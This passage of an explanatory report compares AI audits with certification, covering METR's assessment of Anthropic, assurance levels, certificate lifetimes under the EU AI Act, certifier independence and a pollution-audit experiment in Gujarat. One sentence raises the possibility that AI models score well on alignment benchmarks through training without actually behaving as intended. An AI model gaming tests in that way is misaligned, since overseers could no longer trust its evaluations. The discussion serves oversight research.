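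Midway through, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it. If a certification scheme had required the check, the certifier would have had to refuse the certificate. METR could only tell readers that the check had not gone ahead. That is better than saying nothing, but it harms a company much less than losing a certificate would.

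### Why no certificate followed

METR set out to estimate a rate of acceleration, and there was no agreed requirement for Anthropic to pass. To certify the company, someone would first have had to choose a maximum rate and a way to measure it. Reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method could have decided whether Anthropic passed.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues more broadly against rushing into verification. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) concerns the risk that people lose control of AI systems. There are no settled methods for measuring this risk. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but training may just have taught models to do well on them. Companies also describe their safety in terms too vague for anyone to confirm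 or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend their time producing evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as possible.

Publication would let rival companies copy safety methods that work and let scientists outside the industry join the argument about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited staff make full openness impossible.

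By that test, the Anthropic assessment fell well short. Its readers have to trust METR about the most important evidence, much as a buyer trusts a certifier. But a certifier works from published requirements, and a buyer can check whether it is accredited. METR's readers have its track record and its own account of what is missing. Heavy redaction takes away much of an audit's main advantage, but the audit was still the better choice here because readers also got the benchmark analysis, which is far more than a certificate would have given them.

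### Grading the audit itself

Audits are easier to compare if auditors state how thorough each one was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. At the higher levels, they rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation.

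The first level, AAL-1, corresponds to best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. The paper suggests this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

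These levels describe confidence in the audit, not the quality of the company's results. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer's security is terrible, and a buyer should still trust its findings more than those of a favorable AAL-1 audit. A company that advertised an "AAL-2 audit" might sound safer than a rival at AAL-1 even if its results were worse.

METR's assessment seems to have had close to AAL-2 access, but it covered only one question about one company. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers, taken together, to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They warn against judging a company by one component, because harm can come from interactions between systems, hardware and management, and can occur even if the company never releases the model. They also want auditors to state the assumptions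 each finding depends on.

The paper is still a proposal. Its contributors come from more than 20 organisations, including METR, the insurance start-up AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions. Some of these organisations could gain from more auditing, which is a reason to want evidence from actual audits that the levels work.

### A trial on two ordinary systems

Most AI systems will never get an eleven-week examination by METR. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) designed a method for these systems that needs fewer resources, described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They call it "assurance" and reserve "audit" for an examination of results, usually after a system is in use and often to find fault. Assurance examines both the results and how people built the system, and it recommends improvements. It is still an audit in the wider sense, since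 it produces a report of findings.

The assessor first identifies who was responsible for what, from the executives who wanted the system to the people it affects, then interviews them and collects data, code, models and documents. Next, the assessor fills in a grid that covers each stage of the system's life, from deciding whether AI is a good idea to monitoring it in use. For each topic, the grid has separate rows for process and outcome, with four ratings from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, on fit with the organisation's work, a team gets the lowest process rating if it never considered how people do the task today. The outcome is "lagging" if the existing way of working is better than the AI system on every relevant point.

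The whole system then receives one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate it.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It meets best practice and the industry's highest standards.

The first grade is a good idea because it separates missing evidence from proven faults. The verdict "not certifiable" in the Austrian trial of emotion-recognition software did not make this distinction. The grades also bring the method close to certification, because a customer could decide to buy only systems with grade 3 or above and would then lose much of the detail that a certificate leaves out.

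The researchers tried the method on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already stopped using. They interviewed four of the firm's employees. The second was a system for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. They interviewed seven people there, including three who would use the system's output. They also presented the method to six experts in AI auditing, assurance or governance and asked for their views.

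Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the method is sound and comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation, and finds problems specific to a system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that timing matters. Advice about a tool that the firm has already dropped comes too late to improve it, while the housing agency could still change its system.

This is encouraging but limited. Members of the team that designed the method carried out both trials and used the first to revise it. They recruited the experts through professional contacts and referrals, and those experts judged the method after a ten-minute presentation. Assessors using the method should identify affected communities, among others, but nobody in either trial was interviewed as a member of one. This is a serious gap for housing assistance, because applicants may know about errors that officials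 haven't noticed. The researchers say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years of whether systems improve more with the method than without it.

### Who checks the auditors?

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, so the buyer of an audit may not know whether the auditor was competent. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered whether the government should support certification of individual professionals, certification of the processes they use, or accreditation of the firms that employ them. The department favoured starting with the professionals because the other two options needed technical standards that were not yet mature.

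That order makes sense because an examiner can test whether someone understands sampling and conflicts of interest before anyone has agreed how to audit a chatbot. But a trained person can still use a poor method. The need for auditors could also grow fast. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thought the UK's assurance market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, over 18 times its 2024 size, if the country removed barriers to adopting AI.

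Under the roadmap, a consortium of interested organisations was to work on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need and guidance on the information they should receive. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so the plan may not reflect current policy. If the consortium completes this work, auditors will be better qualified, but buyers will still have to read their reports.

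Brundage and colleagues want more direct supervision. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This non-profit body would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

A 2025 Californian bill, SB 813, would have had the state approve private bodies, which supporters call independent verification organisations, to examine AI developers and certify those that met their standards. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm their AI caused. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. Despite the word "verification", these bodies would have been certifiers, and their certificates would have carried far more legal weight than IEEE's mark. The legal protection would give developers a strong reason to apply, but it would also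 leave some injured people without compensation if the certifier had made a mistake. Quiniou's plan for court software left the same problem unsolved.

### New York's compulsory audit

An audit can be compulsory without being certification. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

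The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the invented CV-screening tool that shortlisted 30% of men and 25% of women, the ratio for women is 25/30, or about 0.83. The auditor calculates ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law does not require a test for age or disability. It also does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it might be breaking other laws on discrimination.

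Compliance appears to be poor. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the rules. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

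The law has made some figures public that voluntary audits might never have produced. But candidates usually see them only if the employer decides that the law applies to it. They then have to work out for themselves whether a figure such as 0.83 is acceptable.

### When an audit is the better choice

An audit suits a new or open-ended question, especially when the reader can act on a complicated answer. METR's work on Anthropic is one example. Another is a hospital that wants to know why its triage software performs badly at night, which a certificate would not explain. A developer preparing a product for release may also gain more from a frank private audit than from a certificate, because the developer can fix the faults before anyone depends on the product.

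Certification works better when many buyers have the same question and assessors agree on how to test for the answer. The camera that detects cracked bottles is a good candidate. A factory manager needs to know that it finds at least 99% of cracked bottles on a line like the factory's own, and would gain little from reading 40 pages about how it works.

An audit can also supply the evidence for a certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish redacted reports and give the full versions to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A certifier could also read the full version. The public would then have a decision from a body that had seen the redacted evidence, but would have to trust both the auditor and the certifier. The certifier would need to check that the audit covered the scheme's requirements and the version of the system on sale.

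Over time, voluntary audits can improve certification schemes. If auditors of hiring tools keep reporting that their samples are too small, a scheme owner can require a minimum sample size that any assessor can check. With 100 men and 100 women, and shortlisting rates of about 30% and 25%, the standard error of the gap is about 6.3 percentage points, so a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 2,500 of each, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and the same difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

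## How long should a certificate last, and what should end it early?

Most AI certificates last between one and five years, but the systems they cover can change every few months. Test results describe only the version an assessor examined, so the certifier has to guess how long they will remain accurate as the system changes. An expiry date limits how long a certificate can stay in force on outdated results, and interim checks and reporting duties can end it sooner.

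### How long certificates last today

Under UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years and then expires automatically. UL Solutions checks the management system at least once a year during that period. TÜV AUSTRIA lists a similar timetable for Trusted AI, the Austrian scheme for individual AI systems, with an annual monitoring audit and recertification after three years.

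AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents are valid for a shorter time. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, says a certificate lasts 12 months and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that is adding an AIUC-1 mark to its registry, describes these tests as red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

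The law limits how long some certificates last. Certificates under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can cover how an AI system handles personal data and last at most three years. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, a notified body's certificate can last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in Annex I products. The extra year has no obvious technical reason, since X-ray software can change as often as face recognition software. The five-year limit may simply match medical-device law, which allows the same period.

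IEEE publishes no end date for its CertifAIEd product certificates. In its guide for developers, the process ends when the certifier grants the mark and adds the product to the registry, though individual contracts may contain further rules. Vienna's email sorter received the mark in 2021, and IEEE SA still presents it as a notable example without saying whether anyone has examined it since. Energy prices rose sharply in 2022, so the customer emails it sorts have probably changed since it was certified.

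| Certificate | What it covers | Longest or usual term | Interim checks | Renewal or early end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | One product | None published | None published | None published |
| Trusted AI | An AI system for a defined use | Three years | Annual audit | Recertification after three years |
| ISO/IEC 42001, from UL Solutions | A management system | Typically three years | At least once a year | Ends early if the client fails to report a relevant change |
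| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | 12 months | Technical tests at least every three months | Not valid without the tests |
| GDPR certification | The processing of personal data | At most three years | Periodic review | Renewable while the criteria are met |
| AI Act, Annex III | A high-risk system, in practice a biometric one | At most four years | Periodic audits of the quality management system | Up to four more years at a time, after reassessment |
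| AI Act, Annex I | AI in a regulated product | At most five years | Periodic audits of the quality management system | Up to five more years at a time, after reassessment |

IEEE does publish end dates for people's credentials. Its certification for professionals lasts three years, and its authorisation for assessors lasts two. A buyer who reads "valid for three years" on an IEEE page may therefore be reading about someone's training. When an assessor's authorisation expires, the products that person examined keep their certificates, and renewing the authorisation doesn't extend those certificates.

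A system assessed by internal control has no certificate that could expire. The maker of the CV-screening tool signs its declaration, keeps it up to date "as appropriate" and needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification. If the company never changes the tool, its 2027 assessment could still be the only one in 2037. The company must monitor the tool in use and correct any problems, but it has no deadline for repeating the bias tests. The Act is therefore most lenient about repeat assessments when no outsider has examined the system, whereas a biometric system with a notified body's certificate needs reassessment at least every four years.

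### Events that should end a certificate

A new purpose is the clearest reason to end a certificate early. Suppose an employer buys the CV tool to shortlist drivers and later uses it to decide which drivers to dismiss. The software is the same, but nobody has tested it on that decision. Under the AI Act, an employer that changes a high-risk system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties, including a new assessment.

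A change to the underlying model is harder to notice. Many companies build products on another firm's language model, and that firm may retire the version the assessor tested. The product then looks the same but gives different answers. The old test results no longer apply, though a certifier need not repeat every check, since the company's complaints procedure, for example, may be as good as before. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the partners behind Trusted AI, goes further and says that unwarranted changes to a certified model will generally lead to the loss of its certificate. It allows careful refinement if the new version goes through the same assessments as the old one.

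UL Solutions certifies only the management system, but it requires clients to report relevant changes before deploying them. These include changes to models, training data, intended purpose, operating environment and important outside suppliers. UL Solutions then decides whether it needs to reassess anything. If a client fails to report a required change, the certificate is no longer valid and the client must stop using it.

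A serious incident should lead to an investigation, but it doesn't always prove that the certificate was wrong. Suppose a factory's certified camera is allowed to miss up to 1% of cracked bottles. If 100,000 cracked bottles pass it in a year, it can miss up to 1,000 and still meet the requirement, and one of those may injure someone. The injury might show that the requirement was too weak. If the camera missed 4,000, the certifier should withdraw the certificate. The certifier may be right to suspend the certificate while it investigates, especially if more people could be hurt.

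Certification criteria can also change while a certificate is valid. When its requirements change, UL Solutions sets a date by which the client must stop using the old certificate, and may let the client continue after further assessment. AIUC-1 changes much more often, every quarter according to Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited for the scheme. A 12-month certificate could be several versions behind when it expires, so buyers need to know which version the auditor used. A transition period is fair when the new criteria only improve the paperwork, but if they respond to a newly discovered attack, waiting for the certificate to expire leaves customers exposed to it.

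### Article 43(4), step by step

The AI Act makes one event decisive for legal conformity assessment, the substantial modification. A change has to meet three conditions to count:

1. It happens after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
2. The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements in Section 2, or it alters the intended purpose covered by the assessment.

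Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider sells no more copies and only the current customer keeps using the system.

If the maker of the CV tool changes the colour of a button, the third condition fails and the maker has nothing further to do. If it starts selling the tool for promotion decisions as well, the purpose has changed and it has to repeat internal control. If it replaces the model that scores applicants, whether it has to repeat internal control depends on what "affected" means. Suppose the new model is more accurate overall but shortlists slightly fewer women, and the gap is still within the company's own limit. Saying that compliance is "affected" could mean that the tool might now fail a requirement or, more strictly, that the old evidence no longer supports compliance. The stricter reading seems better, since bias tests on one model are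 poor evidence about another. But under internal control the provider judges its own product, and the lenient reading saves it work.

A provider that used a notified body has less freedom. Under Annex VII, it must tell that body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. A supplement is valid only as long as the certificate it supplements, so a provider can't postpone expiry with a series of small updates.

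### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exemption, the provider of a tool that learns from every new application might need a new assessment every week.

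How strict the exemption is depends on how precisely the company describes the planned changes. Suppose the company documents that its CV tool will retrain each month on applications from German employers, and that the gap between the shares of men and women it shortlists will stay below six percentage points. If the gap reaches nine points in July, the change is outside the plan and the company can't rely on the exemption. But if the company wrote only that "selection rates may vary as the system learns", a nine-point gap might count as planned. The Act requires a detailed description and an explanation of how the system will stay compliant, so an authority could reject the vague version.

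The exemption covers only systems that keep learning. Developers who freeze a model and replace it every few months must rely on the general definition, which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. This exclusion probably applies to a well-described schedule of updates, but these developers have less certainty than developers of learning systems.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a similar arrangement called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its fracture-detection software on images from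 a new brand of scanner, and release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of fractures in a fresh set of images. The authorisation doesn't cover changes that fail the test or aren't in the plan.

The FDA's arrangement covers frozen models as well as ones that keep learning, and the agency reads every plan before the device goes on sale. In the EU, a notified body would read the equivalent section of the documentation for a biometric system, but for a hiring tool only the provider has to. Planning changes in advance is a good idea under either system, because the developer has to decide what counts as an acceptable result before seeing it. The FDA's version is more reliable because the regulator has also agreed to the limits.

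### Suspension and withdrawal

If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the Section 2 requirements, Article 44(3) lets it restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. It must first consider what would be proportionate. The provider can keep the certificate by correcting the problem within a deadline the notified body sets. The notified body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

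Suppose a casino uses a certified system to recognise banned gamblers at the door. The supplier adapts it to a new type of camera, and its false matches double. The notified body might give the supplier 60 days to fix this. If the system still works well with the old cameras, restricting the certificate to those cameras would be enough. If the cause is unknown, suspension is safer, since the supplier can get the certificate back once it has found and solved the problem. Withdrawal makes sense if the supplier can't fix the system or hid the fault.

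Under Article 45, a notified body that restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate must tell the national authority that oversees it and the other notified bodies. This makes it harder for a supplier that loses its certificate in one country to get a new one quietly in another. But Article 45 does not require anyone to tell the casino or the people at its door.

None of this applies to internal control, because there is no certificate to suspend. Any action has to come from a market surveillance authority.

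### How quickly a certificate goes out of date

Suppose a provider changes its system every three months, and each change has a 5% chance of being material, meaning the certifier would have needed to look at it. If the changes are independent, the probability that none of the first *n* changes was material is 0.95^*n*. A one-year certificate covers three changes, because the fourth arrives just as the certificate expires.

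| Length of certificate | Changes before expiry | Chance of no material change by the end | Chance that the certificate is still accurate on a random day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Three years | 11 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Four years | 15 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Five years | 19 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The last column matters more to a buyer, who usually sees a certificate partway through its term. Even so, almost a quarter of buyers who rely on a three-year certificate would be relying on an examination that a later change had made out of date.

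The 5% is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. At 1%, a three-year certificate has a 0.90 chance of reaching its end without a material change, while at 20% the chance is 0.09. The calculation also assumes that nobody reports or catches a material change, that the provider never reverses one, and that nothing else makes the certificate wrong. Real changes probably aren't independent, since a company that replaces its model may change much else in the same month. The example shows why a certifier choosing a term should first ask how often the applicant releases new versions, but it can't show that three years is too long for every system.

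Reporting can matter more than the length of the certificate. Suppose the provider reports 80% of its material changes in time for the certifier to deal with them. Then 1% of all changes are material and unreported, and a three-year certificate has a 0.90 chance of reaching its end without such a change. That chance is higher than for a one-year certificate with no reporting. If the provider reports only 20% of its material changes, the three-year certificate's chance falls to 0.64.

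### When the world changes and the system does not

A frozen system can also stop meeting its requirements because the cases it receives change, a common cause of drift in performance. Continuing to measure accuracy can reveal this, but it requires the correct answers. A factory can get these by having a person re-examine a sample of bottles, but an employer will never learn how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job.

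Schweighofer and colleagues recommend monitoring the system's inputs when the answers are too expensive or unavailable. They justify this with an inequality:

|err_p(*f*) − err_q(*f*)| ≤ *d*(*p*, *q*)

Here *p* stands for the cases in the assessment and *q* for the cases the system receives now. The two err terms are the model *f*'s average errors on each, measured from 0 to 1. The distance *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that *p* and *q* give to the same group of cases. If *d* is small, the average error can't have changed much.

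Suppose the bottle camera missed 0.5% of cracked bottles in the assessment, when all the bottles were clear. Now 10% are green and the rest are unchanged. The distance is 0.1, so the share of missed bottles can rise by at most ten percentage points, to 10.5%. It may not rise at all if the camera detects cracks in green glass just as well. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore suggest treating a shift as a warning and then checking the system on a small, recent sample with known answers.

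The inequality assumes that the correct answer for any given case stays the same. If a supreme court changes the law, an AI tool used in court still receives the same kinds of cases, so a monitor of its inputs would not detect the change. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to watch for such events.

### Why testing again is not enough

The natural response to drift is to retrain the model and repeat the test. Retraining can make a model worse at what it did well before, so the camera's retrained model needs tests on clear bottles as well as green ones. Repeated testing also has a statistical problem.

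In the earlier example, the camera had to find all 299 cracked bottles, and a camera that missed 1% would pass by luck about 5% of the time. Suppose a company submits twelve versions over three years, and each misses 1%. If each is tested on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. A company that keeps making small changes and trying again can eventually get a certificate without improving the camera.

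Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this. In fixed sequence testing, each version is tested at the full 5% level, but once one fails, no later version can pass, even if the failure was bad luck. The fallback procedure instead divides the 5% among the planned versions. With five versions, each gets 1%, and the first must find all of 459 cracked bottles. If it passes, its 1% is added to the second version's, which is then tested at 2% and must find all of 390. If the second fails, its allowance is lost and the third starts again at 1%. The chance of passing any inadequate version stays at or below 5% across all five.

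These methods require larger samples and deciding in advance how many versions to expect. Few software companies could say how many updates they will release in the next three years. Schweighofer and colleagues present the methods as part of ongoing research and say much more work is needed on how particular changes affect a certificate.

### Who notices, and who has to report

A fixed term is the easiest rule to enforce, because anyone can check the expiry date. But it requires unnecessary reassessment of systems that haven't changed, and a system that changes mid-term may not be reviewed until the certificate expires. Annual checks shorten that delay if the certifier carries them out. TRUSTe, a US privacy certifier, missed many of its annual recertifications.

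Event triggers require little work until something changes, but they depend on the provider to report the change, and usually only the provider knows about it. The provider also has reasons not to report it. Under the terms of UL Solutions, any further assessment is an additional service, and a report could lead to suspension. If the provider stays silent, the certificate becomes invalid, but a buyer looking at it would see no difference. UL Solutions can make unannounced inspections, which gives providers some incentive to report changes.

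A simple improvement would be to put the version numbers of the system and its underlying model on the certificate and in a public register. A customer could then compare them with the product it bought, without having to trust the provider or understand statistics. This wouldn't detect drift. A provider could also change a model without changing its number, but that would be much more obviously deceptive than failing to report the change.

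Continuous monitoring, which Quiniou wanted for learning systems in courts, is the best way to catch drift but also the most expensive, because someone has to build the monitor, investigate its alarms and pay for correct answers to check the system's outputs against. The live data usually belongs to the provider or its customers. If the provider runs the monitor and decides which alarms to pass on, the certifier still depends on the provider's reports. A scheme could require some alarms to go straight to the certifier, though customers may object to sharing information about their applicants or patients. The quarterly tests in AIUC-1 are a reasonable compromise, since an outside tester can attack an agent without seeing any customer's data.

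### Certificates that depend on a particular configuration

An AI agent can change in more ways than a bottle camera. Its developer may give it a new model, new instructions or access to another tool, and any of these can change which actions it takes without asking for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an "autonomy certificate" whose validity depends entirely on such changes.

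The certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the lowest level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the fourth, the agent works alone but needs approval for some actions. At the fifth, the user can only watch or switch the agent off. The developer applies by giving an independent body a working agent and a written case that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body then runs its own private tests.

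Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, each certificate applies to one set of technical specifications and one operating environment. If either changes, the developer has to submit the updated agent and a new case, though minor updates can go through a faster procedure. They give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which creates more situations in which the agent ought to ask for approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also change how it divides work with people.

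This matches the certificate to the system more closely than any fixed term, but it could be impractical. A developer that edits its agent's instructions every week would need 52 renewals a year. The fast procedure would help only if someone defined "minor", which raises the same difficulty as defining "affected" in the AI Act. The proposal also wouldn't catch drift, because an agent can start receiving different requests while its specifications and environment stay the same. Feng and colleagues suggest storing the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. Software could then reject an agent whose configuration no longer matched its certificate, which would make unreported changes much easier to detect.

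### What a sensible combination might cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a full assessment takes 40 days of an assessor's time, an annual check takes 8, and a reassessment after a material change takes 20. Over three years, certifying a system afresh every year would take 120 days, while a three-year certificate with two annual checks would take 56. If the system changes quarterly, each change has a 5% chance of being material, and the provider reports 80% of material changes, reassessments would add about 9 days on average, for a total of 65.

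The combination costs little more than half as much as annual certification, and it leaves fewer unreported changes if the provider reports four out of five. That seems a good arrangement for a bottle camera on a stable production line. If a developer changes an agent every month, reports would arrive constantly, and many would require a judgement about what counts as material. A one-year limit with quarterly tests is easier to justify for such an agent, even at a higher price. The CV tool's maker could reasonably have a three-year certificate, but the certifier should repeat the bias tests every year and whenever the scoring model changes, since rejected applicants can't detect bias themselves.

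## What makes a certifier independent?

A certifier is independent to the extent that it can refuse a certificate without being worse off. In most AI schemes the applicant chooses and pays the certifier, so refusing can cost it money. Suppose a certifier charges €30,000 for a three-year certificate and expects a typical client to renew twice. It earns the first fee whatever it decides. But if it refuses a borderline hiring tool, the client may go to a more lenient competitor, and the certifier would lose €60,000 in expected renewal fees.

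Concern for its reputation can give a certifier a reason to be strict, because buyers will eventually ignore a certificate that anyone can get. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. It also cites research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

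### What the formal rules require

ISO/IEC 17065:2012 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 covers certifiers of AI management systems and builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the older standard for certifiers of any management system. Notified bodies must meet the requirements in Article 31 of the AI Act.

None of these rules stops the applicant from paying the certifier. ISO/IEC 17065 defines impartiality as the presence of objectivity. *Impartiality*, a European Union Agency for Railways glossary entry that quotes the standard, explains that a certifier is objective if it either has no conflicts of interest or keeps them from distorting its work. A certifier with a conflict can therefore still count as impartial.

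The firmest rule is that a certifier may not help to design, make, install, maintain or distribute a product that it certifies. If the scheme also covers the client's management system, the certifier may not advise on that system or carry out the client's internal audits. European Accreditation's *Question 48.14 Management of CB's impartiality* (2024), guidance from the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, does allow it to advise the same client in fields where it doesn't certify, as long as it assesses the risk to its impartiality. A testing company could therefore certify a bank's credit-scoring tool while earning ten times its certification fee from advising the bank on fire safety. The larger contract could influence the certifier even if nobody at the bank mentioned it.

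Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, consultancy given to a client by a body linked to the certifier also significantly threatens impartiality. A recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying that client. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* describes certifiers that hire individual auditors on contract, most of whom also work as consultants. The two-year rule refers to a linked "body", so it is debatable whether it covers a single freelancer. A similar question arises for TÜV AUSTRIA, which certifies AI systems and part-owns the company that prepares applicants.

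Another safeguard is to have different people evaluate the product and decide whether to certify it. ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012) covers evaluation, review and the certification decision in separate clauses, and requires that whoever makes the decision took no part in the evaluation. This makes it harder for one friendly assessor to pass a client. But both people may work for the same employer, which wants the client to return, and the decision-maker relies mainly on the evaluator's file.

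ISO/IEC 17065 also requires a "mechanism for safeguarding impartiality", which is often a committee. European Accreditation's *Question 43.9 ISO/IEC 17065 Cl. 5.2.1 Person Mechanism for Impartiality* quotes the rule that no single interest may predominate, with all of the certifier's own personnel counting as one interest. A2LA, an American accreditation body, gives the example of a committee made up of two employees and the scheme owner, where each employee's input can carry half the weight of the owner's. The committee might object to an extra fee for faster decisions. If management ignores its advice, members can take appropriate action, such as alerting the authorities or the accreditation body, within the limits of confidentiality.

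The committee's effectiveness depends on its members. European Accreditation (2025) says that committee members at management-system certifiers need not meet competence criteria unless they take part in certification work. The certifier also decides whom to invite. A2LA's examples of possible members include clients, regulators and other certifiers, but nobody who represents the people a product affects. A committee overseeing the certification of hiring tools could therefore fit A2LA's description without anyone representing job applicants.

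Accreditation is supposed to catch certifiers that break these rules. But accreditation bodies such as A2LA charge the certifiers they examine, so they have a similar conflict of interest. Certifiers have less room to shop around in the EU, where each country has a single, non-profit national accreditation body, than in the United States, where several compete.

Article 31 of the AI Act is stricter on some points. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its top managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that might conflict with their independence. It also needs staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, and liability insurance unless its government bears the liability. A national authority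 designates and monitors notified bodies. But most providers that need a notified body can choose which one to hire, and Article 31 has no rule for setting the fee.

### An experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the price, though the scheme had safeguards that looked sensible. Audit teams needed relevant qualifications and fresh approval every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their approval.

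Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of the plants under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
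2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits. The median gap between the audit and this back-check was ten days.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

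Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the back-checks. Some auditors probably never took the measurements, since an audit often cost less than the measurements would have. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

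The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, but did not end the practice. These auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the trial.

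Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four researchers' own research network, reports a 28% fall. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties may explain this pattern. The regulator used its harshest measures, closure notices and disconnection from utilities, in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold.

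The size of the fall is less certain than the change in auditors' reports, because it depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were real.

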